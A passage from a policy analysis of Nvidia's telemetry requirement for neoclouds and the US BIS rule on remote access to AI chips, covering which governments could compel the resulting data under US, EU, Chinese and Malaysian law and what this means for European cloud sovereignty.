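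Within weeks, on 30 November, Nvidia extended the condition to neoclouds everywhere outside the United States, whether or not they wanted partner status. Between the two steps, Nvidia's board had reportedly forced Jensen Huang to resign, then reinstated him, and had set up a committee on national security and export controls. Huang was due to testify in the Senate three days after the announcement. The timing suggests that Nvidia wanted to bring Congress a remedy, though the new BIS rule also gave it legal reasons to act.

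The requirement closely fits the Megaspeed case, since Megaspeed is a foreign company that rents out chips, but it fits other cases less well. The Houston businessman who pleaded guilty to smuggling ran an American company, and a foreign university or ministry that buys chips for its own use is not a neocloud. A US cloud company with a data center in Malaysia also appears to be exempt, because the reported wording depends on the provider's nationality, not the location of its chips.

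### What Nvidia has left open

Voltgrid News reported that Nvidia's release gives no start date, doesn't list the chips covered, and doesn't explain what happens to an operator that refuses. If the requirement starts with Blackwell, it will miss the H100s and H200s that recur in smuggling cases. If it includes those older chips, Nvidia will be relying on a service that can't yet attest them.

The start date raises a similar question about hardware that customers already own. Nvidia can refuse to sell a company more chips, but it has less power over one that has bought all it needs. Nvidia might withhold repairs or software support, or report the company to the US government. An operator deciding whether to comply would want to know which of these penalties it faced.

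It's also unclear who will show the data to BIS. According to Voltgrid News, Fleet Intelligence lets customers verify the identity and location of their products for BIS audits. According to TechRadar's *Protecting US national security and advancing US technological leadership are core priorities*, Nvidia does the verifying. If customers do it, an operator can download a signed report and read it before handing it over. If Nvidia does it, it could answer from its own records, and the operator might never learn what BIS had seen. The release doesn't state whether BIS will receive data outside audits.

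Nvidia is also hiring a vice president for global intelligence and national security. According to TechRadar, the executive's team will work with intelligence agencies to assess the risks of Nvidia's products, services and customers. Fleet Intelligence would be an obvious source of information about customers, so operators would want to know whether the team can read their telemetry and whether it can share what it learns with the agencies.

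Nvidia will also continue its "post-shipment verifications", visits to check that products are still where they are permitted to be. These could catch some of what the software misses, because a visitor can open a crate, look for servers without the agent, and compare the serial numbers in the racks with the signed inventory. But Nvidia hasn't disclosed how often it will visit or what it will do if a customer refuses access, as Megaspeed partly did.

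### The government's rule on remote access

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) contains one set of controls based on where chips go and another based on who uses them. The first set includes the license requirement for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. Companies with a US headquarters or a US ultimate parent are exempt from that requirement. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) adds the United Arab Emirates to the list, probably because the rule also restores older requirements for a wider group of countries.

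The exemption for US companies depends on reporting. The law firm Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) says the US recipients must report monthly, but the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) says whoever exports or transfers the chips must report.

The second set of controls applies to data centers anywhere in the world. A supplier needs a license if it knows that its chips will go to a data center that provides a large amount of computing power to a company based in a restricted country. The restricted countries are Macau and those under a US arms embargo, including China, Russia and Iran. A company counts as based where its ultimate parent is headquartered, so a Singapore subsidiary of a Chinese company counts as Chinese. The controls also cover access through intermediaries.

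The rule sets the limit at 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP), a measure that export officials use to compare chips. A chip's TPP is its peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. For an H100 doing 16-bit arithmetic:

989 × 16 = 15,824

Dividing 12 million by 15,824 gives about 758 chips, which is consistent with TechCrunch's figure of about 750. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) repeats TechCrunch's figure.

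This is a low limit for a rule whose stated aim is to hinder the training of advanced models. At 40% of peak speed, 758 H100s would need more than ten years to perform 10²⁶ operations, the level at which US developers once had to report a training run. The same chips could run a finished model for a great many users, which the rule is also meant to prevent. But the low limit requires operators to investigate many fairly ordinary customers.

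A supplier can't avoid the rule by choosing not to ask. BIS expects it to obtain and keep records of the checks a data center makes on its customers, including whether companies or people from restricted countries own or control those customers. If the data center won't provide enough information, the supplier has to treat this as a red flag and resolve it before shipping, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). Katten describes a stronger consequence, which is that the law presumes the supplier knows of a prohibited use.

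Operators have duties of their own after the chips arrive. If a data center in Johor starts by serving Malaysian banks and later rents 1,000 H100s to a Chinese company, the operator needs a license for the change. This applies even if the original sale was legal or the operator bought the chips from someone else. For shipments without a license, the supplier has to warn the recipient about this requirement in advance.

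### When the rule takes effect

Press reports give different effective dates for the rule. Tom's Hardware reported in *New US rules aim to close loophole, restrict Chinese firms’ remote access* that the requirements would take effect in 90 days. The Federal Register text makes the rule effective on publication, which BIS dates to 19 November 2026 in *Advancing national security through technology leadership and vigilant export controls*.

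The 90 days are a transition period for data centers that were already providing large amounts of computing power to companies from restricted countries. They must obtain a license by about 17 February 2027 or "face future export restrictions". Shipments already on their way got 30 days. BIS is accepting comments until 19 January 2027, but Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) warns that companies have to comply in the meantime. It adds that the rule leaves unclear which existing arrangements qualify for the 90 days.

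### Why a rule about users needs more data

Location data can't show who is using a chip, and the user can change several times a day.

Suppose a Chinese company's Singapore subsidiary rents 400 H100s from an operator in Johor. A Malaysian reseller rents another 400 at the operator's second site and passes them on to the same Chinese company. Each rental comes to about 6.3 million TPP, well below the limit. But if the two sites are "linked", meaning that they share work or resources as one system, the rentals are counted together, and their total of about 12.7 million is above the limit. To notice this, the operator has to know who owns the subsidiary and who the reseller's customers are, and add up rentals under different names.

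| Question under the rule | What answers it | Does Fleet Intelligence collect it? |
|---|---|---|
| Are the chips in one of the five countries? | The location of each server | Yes, though how reliably is unclear |
| Is the buyer's ultimate parent American? | Company registers and ownership records | No |
| Does a tenant belong to a company from a restricted country? | The tenant's identity and its owners | No |
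| Is the tenant passing capacity on to someone else? | The tenant's own contracts and customer list | No |
| Does the total exceed 12 million TPP? | Chip models, rental records and links between sites | Only the chip models and numbers |
| Is the work exempt? | What the tenant's software does | Only clues |

The last question comes from an exception for "commercial recommender systems", the software that suggests products or videos to users of online shops and social networks. BIS exempted these systems because it considers them less dangerous. The exception helps a Chinese retailer that rents chips in Singapore, but to rely on it, someone has to establish that the chips are being used for recommendations. This check would be unnecessary if the rule treated all work alike, so an exception meant to spare harmless tenants could expose more of their work than the rest of the rule does.

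Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer expects suppliers and operators to demand more information about who their customers' customers are, who owns them, and how they use computing capacity. Existing contracts may not entitle an operator to ask for it. If a tenant refuses, the operator may have to choose between losing the tenant and losing its next delivery of chips.

Nvidia's requirement and the government's rule therefore call for mostly different information, though they arrived at nearly the same time. Fleet Intelligence can help show that chips are still in Johor, but suppliers will get most of what the user rule demands from questionnaires, contracts and ownership charts. A neocloud could enroll every server and still be unable to buy chips because it wouldn't name a tenant. Nvidia would also learn more from both sources together than from either alone, because a list of tenants would let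 it match the telemetry to named customers.

*Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), the January rule under which BIS began considering H200 sales to China, already called for customer checks to prevent unauthorized remote access.

### The dispute over BIS's authority

Export law traditionally covers goods, software and technology that one party sends to another. BIS used to advise that providing computing power was not an export, since the provider doesn't ship anything to the user. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that BIS had supported a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, that would have given it authority over such services. If BIS needed a new law to regulate them, it presumably still does.

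BIS answers that the new control is a "logical extension of existing controls". A license requirement from November 2023 already covered chips destined for companies headquartered in restricted countries, wherever those companies operated. BIS reaffirmed this in May 2026, as Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) explains. On this view, a chip in Malaysia that runs a Chinese company's workloads counts as destined for that company, whoever owns the chip.

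BIS goes further and maintains that the 2023 rule already prohibited exporting chips to third countries to rent them to Chinese companies. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) ridicules this claim, because the 2023 rule didn't mention renting and many companies had built data centers assuming it was legal. Morrison Foerster calls BIS's statements about past deployments "contestable".

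To get a license within the 90 days, some operators have to describe services that BIS now says were illegal from the start, and the application could become evidence against them. They have a strong reason to take legal advice before they give anyone, including their chip supplier, records of past tenants.

Nvidia has asked Congress to give the rule a statutory basis and says it will implement the rule worldwide in the meantime. Even if a court ruled against BIS, Nvidia's customers might still face the same limits, because a supplier can impose them by contract.

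### The Chip Security Act

Senator Tom Cotton, a Republican, introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, and a bipartisan group introduced a version in the House. As introduced, the bill would give the Commerce Department 180 days from enactment to require advanced chips to have a location-verification mechanism before export.

The export license holder would have to report to BIS if it received credible information that a chip was in the wrong place, had gone to a different user, or had been tampered with. The bill would also allow the department to keep its own record of where exported chips are and who is using them. It addresses confidentiality only by requiring the department to make it a priority. It doesn't set a deadline for the government to delete the data or give operators a right to know who has read it.

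Voltgrid News reported that the bill was still pending when Nvidia made its announcement. It will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027 unless both houses pass it first, though its supporters could reintroduce it.

A company would have to report only when it had reason to suspect that something was wrong, whereas Fleet Intelligence sends data every minute. As introduced, the bill would therefore require much less routine data from an honest operator than Nvidia's service collects by default, though Commerce could narrow the difference by fully using its power to keep a record.

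### Earlier programs that traded data for access

BIS has offered operators clearer terms before. Under its 2024 Data Center Validated End User program, suppliers could send chips to an operator without applying for a license each time if the operator accepted vetting and on-site reviews and reported regularly to BIS. The operator knew which agency would receive its data and what it would get in exchange.

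The AI Diffusion rule of January 2025 extended the idea. It divided countries into tiers, limited how much computing power many of them could import, and gave larger allowances to companies that met security and reporting conditions. Exporters had until 15 May to comply with most of it, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*. BIS announced in May that it wouldn't enforce the rule, so the new reporting conditions were never tested.

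Holland & Knight notes that the November 2026 rule formally repeals it and removes the Data Center Validated End User authorization. An operator in Malaysia now has to disclose a great deal about its tenants without getting the standing approval that the earlier program offered in return.

### What Nvidia, Congress and buyers want

KIOS's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang testifies to Senate committee* (2026) reports that Huang told senators in his opening statement on 3 December that he "did not see clearly enough, until recently, Nvidia's place in geopolitics". He also said that Nvidia hadn't sold restricted chips to any customer it believed was diverting or would divert them, according to The Straits Times' *Takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang’s grilling by US senators*. This defense depends on what Nvidia believed, and therefore on how much it had tried to find out. Tom's Guide's *Nvidia’s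 Jensen Huang grilled by Congress over AI chip smuggling* notes that his prepared testimony presented Fleet Intelligence as part of the remedy.

Nvidia would rather have Congress and the administration decide which chips may go where, and in what quantities. That would relieve it of decisions it now gets blamed for. Senator Warren doubts that the company welcomes limits as much as it claims. According to Hendrix, she told the hearing that Huang had "lobbied hard" to remove export restrictions from the previous year's defense bill.

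Many legislators want closer monitoring but distrust the company that would carry it out. Senator Tim Scott, the committee's Republican chair, asked whether companies could be trusted with America's most sensitive technology "without perpetual oversight". After Nvidia's general counsel testified to two House committees, Representative Brian Mast said that the company seemed to have had the controls of a video game chip maker. Warren also criticized the Commerce Department, which she said had reportedly muzzled investigators looking into Megaspeed.

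Sellers and operators are mainly worried about delay. Richard Rudometkin, the sales executive at International Computer Concepts, told Martin that his Malaysian customers had already passed background checks and now faced "an entirely new layer of compliance". He hopes installing Fleet Intelligence will help them get approved, but the rule's published summary doesn't offer faster approval to companies that accept monitoring. His customers could end up with Nvidia's agent on their servers and still face a long wait for a license.

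### Whether an operator can meaningfully consent

A neocloud agrees to enroll in the sense that someone there fills in Nvidia's application and installs the agent. How voluntary this agreement is depends on what would happen if the company refused.

Under the early November condition, a company that refused lost the advantages of partner status but could still buy chips. This was something like a bargain, although preferred access to scarce chips can decide whether a cloud company grows. Under the later requirement, a company that refuses may lose its supply altogether. It could switch to AMD's chips, but it would have to persuade its tenants to switch too, and many of them have written their software for Nvidia's. Few companies would refuse, even if they objected strongly to what the agent collects.

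This argument has limits. Companies often accept terms they dislike from powerful suppliers, and a neocloud spending tens of millions of dollars can afford legal advice. Buyers of export-controlled goods have also long had to declare where the goods will be and accept inspections. Part of the pressure comes from the law and would exist even if Nvidia had ten equal competitors. Any American supplier would take a serious legal risk by selling chips to a data center that refused to answer its questions.

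But this defense covers only the data needed for export compliance. It gives Nvidia good grounds to insist on a chip's identity, its location and some information about tenants. It doesn't justify requiring a neocloud to send data on tensor-core activity to a supplier that invests in its competitors. To justify collecting that data, Nvidia would have to argue either that the operator agreed freely, which is doubtful when supply depends on agreeing, or that the service benefits the operator, who should still be able to turn it down.

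Nvidia could settle much of the question by letting neoclouds meet the requirement with attestation and location data alone. Any other data they sent would then be far closer to voluntary. Tenants would still not have been asked, but they would have less to object to.

### Whether a private rule avoids public checks

BIS had to publish its rule, explain its reasons and identify the legal powers it was using. Companies can object in written comments and mark trade secrets so that BIS doesn't publish them. Lawyers can argue that the rule exceeds BIS's statutory authority, as several already have. Nvidia, by contrast, announced its requirement in a press release that leaves out the start date and the penalties. Nvidia doesn't need a statute to set conditions of sale, and the US government could end up with data that it would have had to justify collecting if it had done so directly.

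But the checks on BIS are weaker than they seem in this comparison. The rule was binding before anyone could comment on it. The Export Control Reform Act exempts most export-control decisions from the usual requirements for public comment and from ordinary review by the courts. A foreign operator that disagrees with BIS can apply for a license, appeal within the department or lobby its own government, but may have few other options.

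Nvidia also has to respect its contracts, and competition authorities could object if a dominant supplier demanded data that it didn't need for compliance. Unlike BIS, it has a commercial reason to limit its demands, since any buyer it drives away could turn to AMD or a Chinese chip maker. A private requirement is also easier to correct, because Nvidia could change the agent within weeks if it collected too much, without waiting for Congress or a new rule.

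The same flexibility should worry people who want strict monitoring. Nvidia could exempt an important customer, let the visits lapse or drop the requirement once Congress loses interest, and it has not publicly committed to announcing any of these changes. Neither a neocloud that objects to the agent nor a senator who wants it on every server has a published text to hold Nvidia to.

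## Which governments can demand the data

Once telemetry reaches Nvidia's cloud, the US government can demand it from Nvidia without approaching the operator. Storing the data outside the United States would change little, because US law generally covers data that a company controls, wherever it is stored. European and Chinese laws restrict such disclosures, but they mostly protect data that is still in Europe or China, and a monitoring agent sends its readings out every minute.

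### The American routes

BIS has the most direct route to the data. Its regulations require companies to keep records of controlled exports for five years and produce them on request. This also applies to companies abroad that re-export the chips or transfer them to someone else. Contracts and correspondence plainly count as records. Telemetry is less clear, but it probably counts if Nvidia relied on it to decide whether a shipment was legal.

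Holding telemetry could also affect what Nvidia is expected to know. The November rule on remote access applies to suppliers with "knowledge" of a prohibited use, which includes awareness that such use is highly probable, according to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026). If 800 of a customer's chips stopped reporting on the same day, Nvidia would find it harder to claim it had no idea anything was wrong.

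BIS can also subpoena documents under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 and ask a federal court to enforce the subpoena if a company refuses. The same act requires the Commerce Department to give export-control information to the responsible congressional committees on request, so a foreign operator's inventory could reach members of Congress as well as investigators.

When an export needs a license, BIS can require reports and site visits as a condition of granting the license. The buyer has to accept these terms before the chips ship, so it can't easily object later.

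These powers are weaker against a foreign operator with no American offices. WilmerHale notes that the November rule imposes obligations on data center operators outside the United States, but BIS can't send officers abroad to seize their files. It can threaten an operator's future supply of chips, for instance by putting the company on its trade blacklist, but getting the data from Nvidia is much easier.

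### Whether the CLOUD Act covers chip monitoring

European politicians who worry about American access to data usually cite the CLOUD Act of 2018. The act requires covered providers to produce data they possess or control, even if they store it abroad, but it doesn't give US authorities direct access to foreign servers, according to Sky News Arabia's *وزير خارجية أميركا يوجه الدبلوماسيين للدفاع عن قانون "كلاود"*.

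The act covers providers of two kinds of service, electronic communication (such as email) and "remote computing", which US law defines as computer storage or processing provided to the public over a network. It's unclear whether a chip maker's monitoring service counts as either.

Fleet Intelligence doesn't look much like a communication service, because customers don't use it to send each other messages. The argument that it is a remote computing service is stronger, because Nvidia stores customers' readings, analyzes them and shows the results on a dashboard, much as other business software does. But Nvidia also collects data for its own purposes, including training models to predict failures. In 2005, a federal court in New York held that the airline JetBlue was not a covered provider, even though it ran a website and held passengers' data. Nvidia could argue that it likewise keeps some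 of its telemetry to run its own business. Nvidia's DGX Cloud is almost certainly covered, but courts tend to judge each service separately.

Whether the act covers Fleet Intelligence matters less than the European debate suggests, because if it doesn't, US authorities can still use ordinary subpoenas, which have long been used to demand documents held abroad. In the early 1980s, a US court fined a Swiss company belonging to the commodity trader Marc Rich $50,000 a day for withholding records. The Swiss government eventually seized documents to keep them from leaving the country.

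Being covered by the CLOUD Act might help Nvidia's customers. The act amended the Stored Communications Act, which generally bars covered providers from volunteering customer records to the government without the customer's consent. Investigators need a warrant or a court order for most records beyond basic account details. To get the order, they must present specific facts showing that the records matter to an ongoing criminal investigation, and a routine audit wouldn't meet that standard. However, Nvidia could argue that customers consented by accepting cloud terms that let it report violations to the authorities.

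A provider can ask an American court to cancel or narrow a demand that conflicts with another country's law. The CLOUD Act's procedure for this covers only the contents of communications and only countries that have a special agreement with the United States. The United Kingdom and Australia were the first to make such agreements. In other cases, a judge may weigh the foreign country's interests against American ones and still order disclosure.

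### European laws that pull the other way

Article 32 of the EU Data Act, which has applied since September 2025, is the European rule closest to the problem. It requires cloud companies and other providers of "data processing services" that hold non-personal data in the EU to take adequate measures to keep foreign governments from obtaining it where this would conflict with EU or national law.

Under Article 32, a foreign order is enforceable if it rests on an international agreement, such as a treaty on mutual legal assistance. Without an agreement, a provider that risks breaking European law by complying may do so only if the foreign legal system requires the order to be reasoned, proportionate and specific. A court there must also be able to review the provider's objections and take account of interests that EU law protects. If these conditions are met, the provider may hand over only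 the minimum amount of data.

A subpoena for one neocloud's records in a specific smuggling case might pass this test, but a standing demand for the inventories of all European neoclouds probably wouldn't, because it isn't tied to a particular suspect or offense.

The provider must also tell its customer about the demand before complying. Law enforcement requests are an exception for as long as secrecy is necessary to protect the investigation.

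Article 32 fits chip telemetry badly, though. A neocloud is clearly a provider of data processing services, but Nvidia could argue that offering a monitoring dashboard doesn't make it one. The article also covers only data held in the EU, so a copy on an American server falls outside it. A regulator might object that a neocloud hasn't taken adequate measures if it routinely sends copies abroad. The neocloud could reply that it is supplying data to a company under a contract, not responding to a government.

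If Nvidia stored European telemetry in Frankfurt, Article 32 would be easier to apply, but a US subpoena could still reach the data because Nvidia would still control it. Nvidia would have a better legal argument against disclosure, though it might not succeed.

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies when telemetry relates to an identifiable person, for example through a host name that contains an engineer's surname. Under Article 48, a foreign order to disclose personal data is enforceable only if it is based on an international agreement, though the regulation allows data to be sent abroad on other grounds. A company that breaches the transfer rules can be fined up to €20 million or 4% of its worldwide annual revenue, whichever is higher.

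Most chip readings don't identify anyone. In September 2025, the EU's Court of Justice confirmed that data stripped of names can be personal for one company and not for another, depending on whether each can realistically identify the people concerned. A temperature reading could therefore be personal data for a hospital that can match it to a patient's scan, but not for Nvidia.

EU trade-secret law could cover much more of the telemetry. Article 2 of the Trade Secrets Directive defines a trade secret as information that is secret, that has commercial value because it is secret, and that its holder has taken reasonable steps to protect. A neocloud's utilization figures could easily meet that definition. Article 4 prohibits using or disclosing a trade secret in breach of a duty of confidence. The neocloud agreed to send Nvidia the figures, so the scope of Nvidia's duty depends on their contract.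 If Nvidia reported suspected smuggling, it might also invoke Article 5, which protects disclosures made in the public interest to reveal illegal activity.

The EU also has a "blocking statute" that forbids European companies from complying with certain American laws. It covers sanctions laws on Cuba and Iran but not the chip export rules.

### China and the chip-importing countries

China's rule is stricter. Article 36 of its Data Security Law forbids organizations and individuals in China to give data stored there to foreign judicial or law enforcement bodies without official approval. If a violation has serious consequences, the fine can reach 5 million yuan (about $700,000), and the authorities can suspend the company's business.

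The rule matters for Nvidia chips that are legally in China, such as the H20s whose safety Beijing questioned in 2025. Suppose Nvidia required a Chinese cloud company to enroll. Article 36 would probably prevent the company from sending its inventory directly to BIS investigators. Sending it to Nvidia would be less clearly forbidden, since Nvidia is a private company. But Chinese officials know that BIS could then subpoena the inventory from Nvidia, and separate Chinese rules restrict exports of data that officials consider important.

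Malaysia has focused on tracking chips and has no comparable rule for telemetry. Its Strategic Trade Act 2010 controls exports of sensitive goods, and the government has added requirements for moving American AI chips out of or through the country. The Straits Times' *Not all data centres need to declare GPUs under new US rule* (2026) reports that the Digital Minister dated these requirements to July 2026. *Malaysia weighs law to monitor data centre operations, chips use* (2026), a news report from November, dates them to July 2025, which matches the trade ministry's announcement. Malaysia's data protection law covers only personal data, so it gives a chip inventory little protection.

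The United Arab Emirates also regulates transfers of personal data, under Articles 22 and 23 of its federal data protection law. In Dubai's financial free zone, under Article 28 of the zone's own data protection law, companies should check that a public authority's request is valid and proportionate before they hand over personal data. Serial numbers and power readings would mostly fall outside these rules too.

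### A German neocloud with a hospital as a tenant

Suppose a neocloud in Frankfurt rents 64 H100s to a private German hospital group, which uses them to analyze X-rays. The neocloud has enrolled its servers in Fleet Intelligence, as Nvidia now requires. It also keeps a customer file, because its suppliers have to check who uses the chips.

| Data | Who holds it | Who could compel it | Who should be told |
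|---|---|---|---|
| X-rays and the model | The hospital and the neocloud | German authorities; US authorities mainly through a treaty request | The hospital, if the demand goes to the neocloud |
| Telemetry and inventory | The neocloud and Nvidia | US authorities through Nvidia; German authorities through the neocloud | The neocloud, unless US law prevents it |
| The hospital's name and owners | The neocloud and perhaps its chip supplier | BIS, through the supplier | The hospital, if the demand goes to the neocloud |

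The X-rays are relatively safe from this route because the monitoring agent doesn't collect them. German social security law also restricts cloud processing of health data to the EU and certain other countries with adequate protection. But telemetry normally isn't health data, so those restrictions wouldn't stop the agent from sending it.

Now suppose BIS is investigating a server distributor and subpoenas Nvidia's records for all its customers, including the neocloud. If Nvidia's general cloud terms apply, Nvidia has to warn the neocloud unless the law forbids this. Nvidia has no contract with the hospital, and so no contractual duty to warn it. The Data Act doesn't clearly require the neocloud to tell the hospital either, because the neocloud itself received no demand. The hospital might never learn that US officials had seen how heavily it used the chips.

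If BIS asked the neocloud instead, the two legal systems would be more likely to conflict. A request for the hospital's name and owners would be fairly easy to handle, because a company's name isn't normally personal data and the neocloud could ask for the hospital's permission in the rental contract. BIS would then probably lose interest, since the 64 chips provide only about a twelfth of the computing power at which the remote-access rule applies.

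A request for login records with the radiologists' names would be much harder to answer. Handing them over could breach Article 48 of the GDPR, but the neocloud could lose its next delivery of chips if it refused. American prosecutors could instead use the mutual legal assistance treaty between Germany and the United States. That would satisfy European law, though it would be slower and wouldn't obviously cover a routine export audit.

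The neocloud could avoid much of this conflict by keeping names out of any data it might have to share. It could number its servers, identify users by codes and store the key to the codes separately in Germany. It would still have to explain to the hospital why the neocloud's chips send data to an American company.

### What governments and operators want

European governments and operators have argued mostly about American cloud companies, much less about American chips. In March 2026, the heads of 25 European cloud and digital companies wrote to Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner. They asked the EU to define sovereignty by who controls a service, not just by whether it is located in Europe, according to InfoCom's *Ευρωπαίοι CEOs ζητούν αυστηρούς κανόνες για την ψηφιακή κυριαρχία* (2026). They also wanted encryption that only the customer can unlock.

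Encryption of that kind protects a tenant's files but does little to protect telemetry, which Nvidia has to read to display it on the dashboard. Chip monitoring raises separate questions for European providers, such as what they must transmit and which documents they need for audits. TecnoAndroid (2026) notes that Nvidia's announcement doesn't address the contractual or technical consequences for these providers.

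The US government is defending its access to data more actively. Sky News Arabia reported that Secretary of State Marco Rubio, in a cable of 23 November 2026 seen by Reuters, told American diplomats to defend the CLOUD Act to foreign officials by 19 December. He objected to the EU's proposed cloud rules and to SecNumCloud, a French security certificate that in his view effectively excludes American companies from some sensitive work. A French official replied that certification is meant to stop others from obtaining European cloud data outside a European legal framework.

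Malaysia's complaint is almost the opposite of Europe's. Its trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, has asked Washington for a list of the companies importing Nvidia's AI chips so that customs officers can check whether the equipment later leaves the country. "We do not even know who is importing these chips," he told Parliament on 1 December, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia chip buyer list to enforce curbs*. He has also called on Nvidia to be more open about its buyers, according to *Govt Urges Transparency From NVIDIA Regarding Its Corporate Partners*.

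Malaysia is also preparing to require data centers to report their electricity consumption and how many GPUs they import, though the GPU requirement would cover only chips subject to US export controls. The government hopes to present a data center bill in 2027. According to The Straits Times, Royce Tan, an analyst at MBSB Research, said that most operators were bound by confidentiality agreements with their clients, and that some provide only the physical infrastructure and may not know much about who uses the chips. He called for a secure reporting system that wouldn't expose commercially sensitive information.

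Operators in Malaysia could therefore have to report to two governments as well as to Nvidia. If Malaysia got its data from Nvidia's service, operators would have less duplicate reporting, but Malaysia would depend on a foreign company, and probably on that company's government, for information about its own data centers.

Gulf buyers have been willing to provide information in exchange for chips. In November 2025, the US Commerce Department authorized two state-backed companies, G42 of the United Arab Emirates and Humain of Saudi Arabia, to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips each. It made the approvals conditional on strict security and reporting requirements. Political relations also affect access to chips. In July 2026, BIS said it would move the UAE to a more favorable export category, citing its status as a major defense partner (Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department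 of Commerce Eases Export Controls for UAE* (2026)).

So far, the clearest objection to the chips themselves has come from China, whose regulator raised concerns about alleged backdoors in the H20. Malaysia and the Gulf states want to keep receiving American hardware, so their silence about telemetry doesn't necessarily mean they are comfortable with it.

### The exporting country's case

Supporters of monitoring can argue that nobody is entitled to buy another country's most advanced technology. If the United States may refuse to sell a chip, it may also sell it on condition that the buyer proves where the chip is. A German neocloud that dislikes the terms can buy something else. On this view, monitoring doesn't override Germany's sovereignty because the neocloud accepted the condition when it bought the chips.

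European countries impose similar conditions. Germany makes foreign buyers of certain weapons agree to inspections after delivery, and German officials have visited buyers' countries to check that small arms are still there. The inspected country may find this intrusive, but given this practice, it would be odd for Germany to claim that an exporter has no stake in dangerous goods after export.

Without checks, the United States might refuse export licenses for whole countries, including to honest buyers. Nvidia supports "first and best access" to American chips for customers in the United States and allied countries, according to Business Standard's *Nvidia tightens AI chip export controls a day before Huang's testimony*. A German operator might reasonably prefer sending a signed location report to waiting months for permission to buy.

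Europe has rejected a broad version of this argument before. In 1982, the Reagan administration tried to stop European companies from using American technology to build equipment for a Soviet gas pipeline. The European Community protested that American controls couldn't keep applying to goods and technology once companies in Europe had them. Reagan lifted the restrictions later that year, although US export controls still apply to many goods abroad.

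The German weapons inspections also suggest a limit to the exporter's case. An inspector can count the rifles in an armory without being notified each time a soldier fires one. Checking that a chip is still in Frankfurt is similar to counting rifles, but collecting minute-by-minute utilization data is more like monitoring every shot. The neocloud also has limited freedom to buy other chips, since few suppliers can replace Nvidia.

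### Whether a cloud can be sovereign if its chips report abroad

In Berlin in November 2025, EU countries agreed to define digital sovereignty as the ability of the EU and its members to act autonomously and freely choose their own solutions, while working with foreign partners when possible. Under this definition, buying American chips doesn't in itself make a cloud less sovereign.

Deutsche Telekom's Industrial AI Cloud in Munich shows how hard the definition is to apply. The German company opened it in February 2026 with 10,000 Nvidia Blackwell GPUs and calls it sovereign. RCR Wireless News' *What Deutsche Telekom's AI factory reveals about Europe's digital independence* (2026) discusses whether it deserves the label and proposes testing five things separately: data, operations, software platform, computing hardware and strategic decisions.

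The site does well on operations because Deutsche Telekom's subsidiary T-Systems runs it, but less well on hardware because Nvidia designed the chips and jointly funded the project. A requirement to report to Nvidia would mainly affect the data and strategic tests. The operator would no longer decide alone what information left the building, and might need Nvidia's approval to stop sending it. But Nvidia's requirement applies to neoclouds, and a telephone company that also rents out GPUs may not count as one.

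The European Commission's *Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026), or CADA, would formalize such judgments. The Commission proposed it on 3 June 2026, and it still needs approval from the European Parliament and the member states. Article 16 sets out four levels of assurance, according to Simmons & Simmons' *Outline on the proposal for the Cloud and AI Development Act (CADA)*. Public bodies would choose a level based on the risk. The law firm Hogan Lovells calls this system the most contested part of the proposal and notes that it builds on SecNumCloud.

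The table's descriptions of the levels come from Mondaq's *European Commission's Proposed Cloud Sovereignty Framework Creates New Compliance Tiers*. The Commission's estimates of how much government data each level would cover are as reported in the German article *Cloud*. The last column applies the levels to Nvidia's telemetry, though it is uncertain how regulators would treat telemetry.

| Level | Main requirement | Expected share of government data | Possible problem with compulsory telemetry |
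|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Storage and processing in the EU | 70% | Telemetry may be stored elsewhere, if it counts as covered data |
| 2 | Demonstrated independence from non-EU countries and a transparent software supply chain | 20% | A non-EU supplier sets a condition of operation, and some of its code is closed |
| 3 | EU ownership and control, with citizenship rules for staff | 9% | Probably little, if the rule looks only at the cloud company |
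| 4 | Full control of the software supply chain and no foreign interference | 1% | Very hard to reconcile with required software from Nvidia |

*Cloud* notes that Level 2 is also meant to rule out remote shutdown by a non-EU country. Nvidia's read-only agent doesn't give the US government a way to do that, but closed firmware makes it hard to prove that no other way exists. Virkkunen has said that the CLOUD Act makes the stricter levels "difficult to reach" for American companies. According to a University of Cologne legal opinion for Germany's interior ministry, which *Cloud* cites, the act covers data in European data centers.

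The hospital in the example could eventually have to make this judgment itself. The original proposal would apply the levels mainly to public bodies. But in November, the European Parliament's lead negotiators suggested that private organizations in critical sectors should assess whether some of their activities need level 2, 3 or 4, according to techUK's *European Parliament CADA Draft Report Launched by Rapporteurs*. Matheson's *European Parliament Presents Draft Report On The Cloud And AI Development Act* (2026) lists healthcare among their priorities. Parliament hasn't adopted its final position, and the law isn't expected before late 2027.

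The draft would let a provider separate critical work from the rest instead of raising its whole business to the higher level. The Frankfurt neocloud could put the hospital's work on a separate group of servers and send only location and identity checks from those machines, if Nvidia agreed.

A cloud whose chips send data abroad can still keep its tenants' files under European law and European control. Calling it "sovereign" can be accurate if the word means only that, but is misleading if it also implies that the operator decides what leaves the data center. Nvidia decides part of that if a neocloud has to run Fleet Intelligence to keep buying chips. A hospital comparing providers would learn more from a list of what data each one sends abroad and who can demand it than from the "sovereign" label.

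## Verification methods that disclose less

An operator can send less information abroad by sending answers instead of data. Suppose BIS wants to know whether 4,000 GPUs licensed for a data center in Johor are still in Malaysia, which is a yes-or-no question. If Fleet Intelligence sent readings from each GPU once a minute, it would send about 2.1 billion sets of readings from that site in a year, and hardly any of them would help answer the question.

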